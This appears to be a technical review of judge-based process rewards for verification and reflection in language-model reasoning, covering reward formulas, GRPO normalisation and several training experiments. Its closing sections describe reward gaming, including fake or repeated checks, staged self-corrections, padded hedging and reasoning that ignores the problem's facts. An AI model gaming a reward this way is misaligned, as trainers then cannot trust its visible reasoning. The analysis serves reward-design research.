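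A small gain in accuracy can still matter when a model is usually right. Kang and colleagues built a detector that stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. This cut token use by 30%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. By that measure, reflection after the first answer had been removing about a fifth of the errors.

Reflection also seems to help indirectly, by improving a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues cut training traces off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers in two other models. Their first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution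 of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers suspect that reflective traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem. If so, reflection can be valuable in training data even when it changes few answers in use.

Checks in the middle of the work look more useful. Lee and colleagues examined cases in which a trace explicitly corrected an earlier step. A judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct. Only 5% of the original steps contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 20% of the replacements. These figures cover only checks that led to a correction, so a much larger number may have changed nothing.

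The models' remarks about their own work were also somewhat predictive of whether a step was correct. Steps that a model later approved were correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% for steps it rejected or doubted. About 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work.

*FoE* (2026) gives a lower estimate of how many errors models correct on their own, but its findings on timing are similar. After a model's first complete solution, its reflections became rarer, shallower and more likely to be left unfinished, so the paper recommends encouraging reflection before that point.

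In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for changes of strategy partway through. Such changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. But accuracy did improve when the researchers prompted a change at moments when the model was very uncertain. The benefit of changing strategy therefore depends on timing, which a judge ignores if it rewards every change equally.

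### Why more review can go with worse answers

Several studies find that traces with more checking and backtracking are less likely to be right. Difficulty could explain this pattern even if the behaviours have no effect, because models struggle with hard problems and also write more about them. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing 16 traces on the same question. They tested ten models on mathematics and science questions and measured how much of each trace was review, meaning text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work.

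For most models, traces with less review were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often correct. For all ten models, traces were more likely to be correct when a smaller share of their steps belonged to abandoned attempts. When the researchers sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the smallest share, accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick.

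Comparing traces on the same question does not rule out reverse causation, because a model that has made a mistake has more to review, and a model that is stuck will try more approaches. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that new hypotheses and analogies were more common in failed traces and came later, which would fit the model turning to them after other approaches had failed.

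The correlation between verification words and correct answers can reverse within one training run. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) counted keywords in a model's solutions to programming problems. After ten steps of fine-tuning, verification words were about twice as frequent in wrong solutions as in correct ones. Ten steps later, they were almost six times as frequent in the correct ones. Over those ten steps, the model's accuracy fell from 38% to 15%.

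Feng and colleagues tested causation by editing traces. They cut incorrect traces off just after an abandoned attempt, then had the model continue both with the attempt left in and with it deleted. With DeepSeek-R1, deleting the first abandoned attempt raised the success rate from 21% to 29%, and deleting the last raised it from 10% to 24%. Replacing the attempt with a short summary helped almost as much. The text of a bad idea therefore continues to influence what a model writes after the model has abandoned it.

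The experiment compares a model that has made a failed attempt with one that has not, so it is evidence that failed attempts do harm. It does not show whether the model would have done better by persisting than by turning back. This matters for rewards because a model can only backtrack if it has first gone wrong or at least started something it gives up. Given two correct rollouts, a reward for backtracking scores the one with the detour higher, while the results of Feng and colleagues are a reason to prefer the one without it.

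### When a model checks without saying so

A model can also improve while writing down less of its checking. Qwen, the more successful of the two models that Gandhi and colleagues compared, stopped commenting on its totals late in Countdown training. A reward based on the number of written checks would have scored its rollouts without these comments lower than equally correct rollouts with them.

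This could also happen with puzzles other than Countdown. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, with no priming, to infer the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Accuracy rose from 20% to 71% while the responses grew shorter. In one example from the paper, the model identifies the rule as reversing the list, applies it and answers, with no check or change of approach that a judge could reward.

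## How does a judge's verdict become a training reward?

To reward a written check, a designer has to turn the judge's verdict into a number and combine it with the reward for a correct answer. The formula for combining them matters most when they disagree, such as when a wrong answer comes with a convincing check. Below, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *j* is the judge's score, from 0 to 1.

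### Adding the score to correctness

The simplest construction is a weighted sum:

$$R = c + \lambda j$$

The weight λ sets how much a perfect judge score is worth compared with a correct answer. With λ = 1.5, a trace with a wrong answer and a judge score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. One with a correct answer and a score of 0.1 gets 1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.15, so training would favour the trace with the wrong answer.

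Suppose a right trace has score *a* and a wrong one has score *b*. The right trace ranks higher if 1 + λ*a* > λ*b*, or equivalently λ(*b* − *a*) < 1. Since *b* − *a* is never more than 1, any weight λ below 1 keeps every right trace above every wrong one. At λ = 1, the worst case is a tie.

Some designers average several terms instead. For their abductive-reasoning models, Salimi and colleagues used

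$$R = \frac{c + v + d}{3}$$

Here *v* is the share of the observed details that the trace accounts for. The direction score *d* is 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. The judge used the problem and the trace to score both. If it failed to return a valid list of details, *v* was 0, which penalized the rollout for the judge's mistake.

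An equal average of *c*, *v* and *d* gives the judge twice the weight of correctness. If *j* is the mean of *v* and *d*, then 3*R* = *c* + 2*j*, which is a weighted sum with λ = 2. A wrong answer with full marks from the judge therefore earns 2/3, while a right answer with none earns 1/3. Each further judged term in the average raises the effective λ by 1. The condition on λ only rules out the worst case. How often a wrong trace outscores a right one depends on how closely the judge's scores follow correctness. Salimi and colleagues' models still became more accurate than models trained on correctness alone.

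### Requiring a correct answer first

Giving the judge's reward a low weight may not be enough to make a policy put correctness first. Writing a plausible check is presumably easier than solving a competition problem, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. They recommend a gate, which counts the easier reward only if the harder one has reached a threshold.

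Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a gate to train models to write programs. Apart from a format term, their reward is

$$R = c + c\,j$$

where *c* is 1 if the program passes all its tests. Their *j* came from a trained reward model, but a judge's score would fit the same formula. Wrong programs earn 0 and right ones earn between 1 and 2, so no positive weight on the second term could put a wrong program above a right one. The bare product *R* = *cj* is harsher, because a right answer with *j* = 0 earns no more than a wrong one. A model that checks its work without writing the check down could then lose the whole reward for a correct answer.

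With either version, when every answer in a group is wrong, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the better attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) does the opposite and uses scores from a process reward model only when every rollout in the group has failed. This gives the policy a signal on its hardest problems, but the group has no correct answer to counteract a mistaken score.

### Scoring steps and stages

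All these formulas still give the good and bad steps of a trace the same reward. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade the steps in 1,000 solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge rated 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers as wrong, about three times the share that Yu and colleagues found with another model and dataset.

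Xie and colleagues therefore attach the judge's verdicts to individual steps. The judge reports whether the trace meets each criterion on a list written for the problem, and at which step. Criteria for sound standard reasoning split a total of 0.8, so if there are four, each adds 0.2 to the step that meets it. Known mistakes split a total of −1. Optional extras, such as confirming a result by another route, split a total of 1, so some kinds of verification directly raise the reward. The researchers then compare each step with the same-numbered step in the other rollouts.

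That comparison is awkward for backtracking, because a rollout that abandons its first approach may do at step 6 what another does at step 3. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, reduce this problem by comparing steps within the same stage of the work. They train agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and give each step the reward

$$\alpha + (0.2 + 0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\alpha = 1])\,\beta$$

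where α is 1 if the task succeeds and −1 if it fails, and β is 1 if the stage meets its goal and −1 if it does not. The bracketed condition equals 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. A language-model judge decides the parts of β that a program cannot. Steps in a successful attempt therefore earn 1.5 or 0.5, and steps in a failed one −0.8 or −1.2. The stage scores count only in groups where every attempt fails or at least 75% succeed. In all other groups, the reward is α alone.

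Scoring steps can also discourage backtracking. For mathematics, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives no step credit after the first wrong step, to avoid rewarding work built on an error. But if a trace flags its own mistake and starts again, the recovery would also get no step credit, however good it was.

### Terms that can only subtract

A designer can also add a penalty for bad behaviour, which an agent can avoid but cannot use to raise its reward. Wang and colleagues use programs to detect repeated or empty commands, and cut the reward for any such step to −1 unless it is already lower. They were concerned that an agent might rerun the same test several times to persuade the judge that it had kept trying to fix a fault.

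*REA-RL* (2025) penalises a trace for reflecting too little:

$$\min\left(0, \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

*D* is the density of words such as "wait" and "check", and *D*<sub>0.2</sub> is the density below which a fifth of responses fall. A response at half of *D*<sub>0.2</sub> loses 0.5, and any response above *D*<sub>0.2</sub> loses nothing, so further reflection earns no bonus. The same formula could use a judge's count instead of keywords. *When to Rethink* (2026) instead penalizes unnecessary rounds of rethinking, with a coefficient of 0.05. At 0.10, the model sometimes stopped too early and lost a little accuracy.

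In GRPO, penalizing one rollout raises the advantages of the others because it lowers the group's mean. *ViRA* (2026) works out the case of twelve correct rollouts, one of which receives a small penalty. That rollout gets an advantage of −3.32 and the others get +0.30, however small the penalty is. By comparison, a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets −1.

### When the weight cancels out

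The same thing happens to a judge's score. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each reward is 1 + λ*j<sub>i</sub>*. If the scores have mean *j̄* and standard deviation *s<sub>j</sub>*, the rewards have mean 1 + λ*j̄* and standard deviation λ*s<sub>j</sub>*, since adding 1 to every reward does not change their spread. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(1 + \lambda j_i) - (1 + \lambda \bar{j})}{\lambda s_j} = \frac{j_i - \bar{j}}{s_j}$$

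and λ has disappeared. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four wrong answers with the same scores would get the same advantages from a weighted sum, because the 1 cancels too.

| λ | Rewards of the four correct rollouts | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
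| 0.1 | 1.02, 1.04, 1.06, 1.08 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1.002, 1.004, 1.006, 1.008 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.003, −0.001, 0.001, 0.003 |

Some training programs use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantages about ±1.16 and ±0.39, but λ cancels all the same.

The cancellation is not quite exact, because programs add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) shows that the denominator then becomes *s<sub>j</sub>* + ε/λ. To halve the advantages in the example, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 with that paper's ε of 10<sup>−6</sup>, or to about 0.00045 with the ε of 10<sup>−4</sup> in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026).

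Gwak and Ritter ran into the problem with a reward that used no judge. A rollout got 1 for agreeing with the group's most common answer and −1 for disagreeing, adjusted by at most 0.05 based on a score computed from the model's own word probabilities. The adjustment was too small to change which answers ranked higher, but when all the rollouts agreed, the entire advantage came from it.

A small λ limits the judge's influence in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. Suppose two correct answers have judge scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and two incorrect ones have scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The correct answers get advantages of 0.94 and 1.06 at λ = 0.1, and 0.68 and 1.27 at λ = 0.5. Lowering λ therefore confines the judge's influence mostly to groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, where its scores alone determine what the policy learns. Such groups can be common, and in the run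 that Yu and colleagues examined, they accounted for more than half of the training steps.

Fan and colleagues regard this as a key advantage of their gate, which lets the policy keep learning to prefer better reasoning after all its answers are correct. That is a good argument if the scores are accurate. But *ViRA* shows that the average squared advantage in GRPO is 1 in any group with unequal rewards, so inaccurate scores affect training as strongly as accurate ones. If the judge scored four correct traces at random, the advantages would be as large overall as if it had ranked them perfectly.

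Omitting the division changes the advantage to λ(*j<sub>i</sub>* − *j̄*). The judge's scores still determine the order of rollouts in these groups, but λ again controls the size of their effect. At λ = 0.1, the best of the four rollouts gets an advantage of 0.03, while a correct answer in a half-right group gets about 0.5. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this change for a different reason, which was that the division gives some questions more weight than others.

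Another option is to normalise each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards, as Liu and colleagues do. At λ = 0.1, the four rollouts then get about ±0.13 and ±0.04 before a final rescaling across the batch. This preserves the weight but not the size of the differences between scores. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with equal weights and eight correct responses, one of which has a secondary score just 0.01 below the rest. That response gets −2.47, which is lower than the −1.87 for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right. The paper's own method can make the secondary scores equal whenever the main reward is at its maximum, which removes this effect but also any useful ranking of correct answers.

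The evidence on dropping the division is mixed, but mostly favourable when scores are graded and noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it made responses better and more varied with such scores, but had little effect with exact, sparse rewards. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that models trained on Countdown generally finished worse with the division. But Liu and colleagues found that dropping it did not improve training on a tool-use task, and that the model failed to learn the required format without it.

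### Counts, flags and grades

The judge can output a count of checks, a yes or no, or a grade, and each creates a different incentive for the policy to write another check. The table shows how much a trace's checks add to its reward at λ = 0.2.

| Score | No checks | One | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Presence flag | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Count capped at three, divided by three | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
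| Grade from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 |

If the count is uncapped, the tenth check adds as much reward as the first. A wrong trace with ten checks earns 2.0, more than a right trace with four, which earns 1.8. A wrong trace with *n* checks scores below a right trace with none only if λ is less than 1/*n*, so no fixed weight can guarantee this ordering unless something limits *n*.

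Comparing rollouts within a group does not limit it either. If one rollout adds a check, its reward rises by λ but the group's mean rises by only λ/*G*, so its lead over the mean grows by λ(1 − 1/*G*). When that lead is divided by the group's standard deviation, four correct rollouts with 2, 2, 2 and 3 checks get advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Rollouts with 20, 20, 20 and 21 checks get the same advantages. A rollout with 30 checks against three with 2 would also get 1.73, so a lead of 28 checks gives the same advantage as a lead of one. But training makes traces with three checks more common, and once they are normal, a trace needs a fourth to score above the group mean.

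A presence flag gives the full reward for the first check and nothing for later ones. This removes the incentive to repeat checks, but a single worthless check still earns the full reward if the judge accepts it. If three of four correct rollouts contain a written check, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, even if it needed no check. Once every rollout contains a check, the flag provides no training signal.

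A grade could give more credit to a check that catches an error than to one that repeats the answer, depending on what raises the grade. Xie and colleagues argue that when a judge gives a whole trace one rubric score, visible self-correction and re-checking raise the score. Such a grade works like a count of those behaviors with an upper limit.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts only reflections that raise the model's probability of a reference answer, and converts the count *n* into tanh(*n*/τ), which levels off at 1. If τ is 2, the first four reflections add 0.46, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation can undo these diminishing returns. If four rollouts have 6, 6, 6 and 7 reflections and nothing else differs, the last still gets an advantage of about 1.73, as long as ε is much smaller than the gap in reward. A hard cap avoids this problem because all rollouts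 above it get the same reward.

If the designer adds up the step scores, every extra step with a positive score raises the total, so the reward can end up partly counting steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a policy could earn very high totals from a process reward model by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies is to reward the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so that most of the scores cancel in the sum. *Stop Summation* (2025) instead uses the lowest step score, which extra steps cannot raise. Scoring the share of steps that are checks still rewards adding checks. In the seven-step Countdown trace from earlier, one more check would raise the share from 29% to 38%, and leaving out ordinary reasoning steps would raise it further.

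## What happened when models were trained on judged reasoning?

When researchers add a judge's score to the reward, they often change other things too. The policy may have to write in a new format, its traces may get longer, or a stronger model may supply criteria for each problem. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the judge's verdicts were worthless. The most informative comparison is between two training runs that differ only in the judge's part of the reward, and few of the experiments below come close to that.

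### Rewards for reflection and cross-checking

*RLVMR* rewards particular behaviours using fixed rules instead of a judge. It trains agents for long tasks in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The agent tags its own steps as planning, exploration, reflection and so on, and the rules reward actions that help to solve the task. Training combines these rewards with one for the final outcome. The method set new records on both simulations, but these results don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the tags, which themselves prompt the agent to plan and reflect.

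Two small student projects from a Stanford course tried process rewards on Countdown. One replaced the ordinary trace with alternating questions and answers, which rules and a small language-model judge could check one at a time. It scored 62.3%, compared with 48.6% for its baseline, though the new format may account for part of the gain. The other trained a half-billion-parameter model to write its search in a form a program could check. Its process reward produced backtracking, but the model scored below the baseline.

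Xie and colleagues tested judged rewards on a larger scale, and some of their criteria cover cross-checking directly. To write the criteria, GPT-5 solved each of about 16,000 mathematics problems several times, then compared its correct solutions with its incorrect ones. During training, the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B judged the policy's traces against these criteria. The researchers compared their step-by-step reward with an earlier method that gives the whole trace one rubric score, and with training on correct answers. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

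| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Correct answers, standard GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| Correct answers, DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric score for the whole trace | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Xie and colleagues used the settings of DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, for their own method, so DAPO is the fair baseline. Compared with DAPO, step-wise scores added 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger, while scoring the whole trace added only 1.7 and 0.8. Compared with standard GRPO, the gain from step-wise scores would appear to be 14 points for each model.

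They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with one kind of criterion at a time. The optional criteria, such as cross-checking, were the closest to a reward for verification. With only these, the model averaged 68.0 when the whole trace received one score, less than a point above DAPO, and 70.9 when steps were scored separately. With only penalties for known mistakes, it averaged 72.0 under step-wise scoring. The one-point gap could easily be noise, but there is no sign here that rewarding extra checks works better than penalising errors.

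The step-wise reward requires the policy to write its solution under numbered headings. When the researchers removed that instruction, the average fell to 67.85, about the same as with DAPO. But without headings the judge could not assign its verdicts to steps, so this test cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the reward. Longer responses are a less likely explanation for the gain. On the hardest fifth of OlympiadBench, the model trained with step-wise scores was 13.4 points more accurate than the one trained with whole-trace scores, although its responses were shorter, averaging 3,645 tokens compared with 5,933.

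Training on whole-trace scores also led to more self-correction than step-wise training. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per response after whole-trace training, 14.8 after step-wise training and 0.9 before any training. Xie and colleagues counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 such phrases, restarted its numbered steps, or repeated headings or many paragraphs. By this measure, 48.1% of responses looped after whole-trace training and 26.5% after step-wise training. For the whole-trace model, 24.2% of looping responses were correct, compared with 53.4% of the rest.

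The researchers blame the whole-trace reward for the looping, but the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of its responses, although it rarely used self-correction phrases. The comparison also leaves out models trained on correct answers alone. Gandhi and colleagues found that such training can make backtracking more common by itself, so it is unclear how much of the self-correction came from the judge's score.

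A separate judge checked whether the reasoning steps were correct. After step-wise training, 14 of 30 solutions to the AIME problems had a correct answer and no wrong step, compared with 10 of 29 after whole-trace training. This is encouraging, but the difference is only four solutions.

### Backtracking that rose without a reward

Salimi and colleagues left backtracking out of their reward because they thought a policy could fake it too easily, but it rose anyway. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Each of the 1,920 training problems required the model either to supply a missing explanation or to assess given explanations. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the two judged terms of the reward, coverage of the observed details and direction of reasoning.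 They also trained a control version of each model on the same problems, rewarding only correct answers.

On one problem, the judge's terms rewarded an improvement in reasoning that didn't change the answer. Early in training, at step 48, the model picked the right answer but started from an assumed explanation and accounted for none of three observed details. By step 1,018, it started from the evidence and explained all three. Its reward rose from 1/3 to 1, while an outcome reward would have been 1 both times.

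The researchers then tested the models on eleven tasks they had not trained on, including medical questions, code debugging and murder mysteries. Models trained with the judged reward scored on average 7.4 points higher than the original models and 2.7 points higher than the controls, so rewarding correct answers accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 7.4-point gain. The DeepSeek model gained the most, rising 30.8 points on the murder mysteries, from 26.4% to 57.2%. But its control reached 56.4%, so the judge's terms added less than a point.

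The 2.7-point difference is good evidence that the judge's terms helped, because the two versions shared their problems, output format and training settings. Every model trained with the judged reward also beat its control on every task. Some of the leads are tiny, though. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B beat its control by 0.25 points, or one question out of 400. The 44 comparisons also come from only four pairs of models, so one lucky training run could improve the results on several tasks at once.

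Extra supervised data does not explain the gain. Fine-tuning two of the models on written solutions to the same problems lowered their average scores by 0.4 points. Outcome-only reinforcement learning on general reasoning problems also lowered them, by 0.8 and 1.7 points.

They also tried each of the judge's terms separately for the same two models. The table shows average gains over the original model, in percentage points.

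| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.91 | 3.77 |
| Correctness and coverage | 6.37 | 4.29 |
| Correctness and direction | 6.26 | 3.93 |
| All three | 8.15 | 7.31 |

The coverage and direction terms each added about half a point or less alone, but together they added 2.2 points for one model and 3.5 for the other. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the two terms complement each other. The larger gain may also come from the judge's greater weight, which is twice that of correctness in the full reward but only equal to it when the judge supplies one term. A run with only one judged term at double weight would help distinguish these explanations.

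Gemini 3 Flash, the separate judge for the finished models' traces, examined only the DeepSeek model, on ten of the test sets:

| Average per trace | Original model | Correctness only | With the judge's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Exploring alternative explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ruling out alternatives | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
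| Details explained (rewarded) | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Direction of reasoning (rewarded) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The change of judge matters because a policy that had only learned the quirks of gpt-oss-120b would not necessarily score well with Gemini. The two judges could still share some biases, such as giving higher scores to prose that looks careful.

More than half of the rise in backtracking, 0.24 out of 0.40, also occurred when only correctness was rewarded. The judge's terms account for the other 0.16, or about one more instance in every six traces. That increase could be an effect of length, since these are counts per trace. Rewarding more detailed explanations encourages longer traces, and if traces grew by 17% and backtracked at the same rate for their length, that would be enough to produce the increase. The other unrewarded behaviours rose by a third to a half over the control,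 so traces would have to grow much more for length to explain those increases.

The direction score may discourage some useful checks. Its prompt treats it as a flaw to assume an explanation and then test whether it predicts the observations. But this is a common way to verify a hypothesis, and Gemini's instructions for counting ruled-out alternatives include a test of this kind (if B were true we would see Y, but we do not). Correctness-only training improved the DeepSeek model's answers while its direction score fell slightly, so better answers do not seem to depend on reasoning in the preferred direction.

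### Rubrics against unsound derivations

Mang and colleagues found that memorised answers are a likely source of "miracle steps", the worst kind of unsound success, in which the right result appears with no derivation. They had a model trained on outcome rewards answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound success. The model may have memorised some of these answers before reinforcement learning began, but the researchers say they have shown only a correlation.

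The researchers then replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. For each problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric aimed at known flaws. A rubric might require the solution to check that an operation is valid before using it, or to prove a pattern instead of generalising from a few cases. Gemini used the rubrics to grade sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict those grades. This Qwen model then provided the reward during reinforcement learning.

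Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, in separate runs with the outcome reward and the rubric score. They then counted a 2024 AIME problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The model solved 26.7% of the problems after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. With so many attempts, these figures show what a model can sometimes do and indicate little about its typical answer, but the rubric-trained model also did better with fewer attempts.

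Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and cases where the model ignored the conditions for an operation fell from 232 to 113. But errors that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to more detailed derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

The two runs differed only in the reward, so the improvement must come from the reward or from chance variation between runs. But the rubric score also carried information from Gemini, a much stronger model, about how to solve each problem. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher. They did not have Gemini score solutions without rubrics because they estimated that this would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

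Rubric training also made the responses longer, which is another complication. Mang and colleagues argue that the policy was not simply padding its answers, because longer responses were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But differences in problem difficulty could make the correlation negative even if the extra length had helped on every problem. A comparison with outcome-trained responses of similar length would be more convincing.

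Gemini also judged the final results, and it could have favoured a model trained on its own standards. The researchers checked its verdicts against human experts' verdicts. Gemini reached an F1 of 0.90 and showed no preference for the rubric-trained model, which makes this the best-validated measurement among these experiments.

The scorer that supplied the reward was less accurate, with an F1 of 0.69 at identifying unsound solutions that had correct answers. Even among the solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were unsound. Rewards from a scorer that makes many mistakes can evidently still improve reasoning, at least over 200 training steps.

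### A reward for the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, used a reward based on the role each sentence plays in the reasoning, without checking whether the reasoning is correct. A small classifier gives each sentence in a trace any of eight labels, such as claim, evidence, "warrant" (a reason that links evidence to a claim), evaluation or monitoring (remarks that track progress or point out an error). The classifier was trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by larger language models, and its average F1 against human labels was 0.67.

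Fixed rules then turn the labels into a score:

$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7V + 0.3C, \qquad C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}} - N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 1\right)$$

*V* is the average validity of the sentences. A sentence scores 1 if its labels match a permitted combination, such as a claim with evidence, and less if they match only partly. *C* depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences. Moving from a warrant to a claim counts as good, consecutive monitoring remarks count as bad, and many other transitions are neutral.

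Suppose a trace has four sentences, labelled warrant, claim, monitoring and claim. Monitoring alone is not a permitted combination, so *V* is 3/4. Two of the three transitions are good and none is bad, so *C* is 0.83 and the total is about 0.78. If the policy leaves out the monitoring sentence, *V* rises to 1 and *C* falls to 0.75, for a total of about 0.93. The score therefore favours leaving out the monitoring sentence, even if that sentence would have caught an error.

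A confident check scores higher. The classifier's instructions to its labelling models include the sentence "The answer is (B), which is correct", marked as a claim with evaluation. That combination is permitted, so the sentence gets full validity whether or not the answer is (B).

Despite these weaknesses, the score worked well as part of a larger reward. Kim and Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, up to 1 for structure and slightly less than 1 for length. A correct answer therefore always earned more than a wrong one, which the equal average used by Salimi and colleagues did not guarantee.

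| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Correctness and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Correctness, length and structure | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The last two rows differ only in the structure term, so comparing them isolates its effect unusually well. Both runs had the same incentive to write long traces, and neither used extra worked solutions. The term added 6.8 points on the kind of problem used in training and 2.0 points on science questions.

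However, Kim and Yang had chosen the lists of good and bad transitions partly by testing which ones best matched the accuracy of seven other models on 39 benchmarks, including GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. This may have made the structure term more useful on these two tests than it would be elsewhere. The experiment also used one small model, so it is weaker evidence of a general benefit than Salimi and colleagues' results from four models.

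The gain depended on keeping correctness in the reward. In preliminary runs with the structure score alone, the traces shrank to a single claim with very little evidence. When the researchers added the length reward but still left out correctness, the model wrote longer, well-structured arguments unrelated to the facts of the problem.

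## What does gaming a process reward look like?

Kim and Yang's run without a correctness reward is a clear case of reward gaming, because the model could score well without reasoning about the question. A reward for verification could fail in several ways. The judge may credit a check that is not in the trace, perhaps because the model wrote that it would check and never did. The trace may contain a check that cannot improve the answer, such as adding 25 + 3 + 4 a second time when the 30 is missing from the sum. Or the policy may repeat a useful kind of check far more often than the problem needs. A more accurate judge would stop crediting the missing check, but it would still correctly label the pointless and repeated checks as verification.

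### Measures rejected before training

Salimi and colleagues considered gaming when they chose what to reward. They assessed seven measures of a trace by whether raising each one would help with each of their seven sources of training problems, and by how easily a policy could raise it by changing its style, length or formatting. They kept coverage of the observed details and direction of reasoning. They left out backtracking, exploring alternative explanations, ruling out alternatives, appeals to what is usually the case, and expressions of uncertainty.

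They single out backtracking and uncertainty as much easier to game than the two measures they kept. A policy could add artificial self-corrections, or hedge every sentence, without reasoning any better. They judged this by inspection and report no training run that rewarded any of the five rejected measures, so the paper does not show that a policy would game them.

The prediction about backtracking is easy to believe, because their judge counts admitted errors whether or not the policy would have made them without the reward. A policy could learn to write a wrong step and then immediately correct it. Even a careful judge would have to count this as backtracking, since the trace does abandon a step.

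A measure's scale also affects how easily it can be gamed. All five rejected measures count instances, so a longer trace can always score higher, while the two accepted measures run from 0 to 1. The accepted measures also have weak points. The judge's prompt for direction gives a stock opening phrase as a sign of the top score, so a policy could learn to start with that phrase regardless of the reasoning that follows.

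Hedging would be even easier to inflate, because the judge counts every "probably" separately. Salimi and colleagues take the rise in expressions of uncertainty, which was not rewarded, as a sign that the model was acknowledging real uncertainty and not just adding filler, but a count of hedging words cannot distinguish the two.

### Repeated steps and added length

In 2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* trained a small Qwen model on MATH problems, adding a process reward model's score for every step to the reward for a correct answer. The trained model was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, and its solutions had many more steps.

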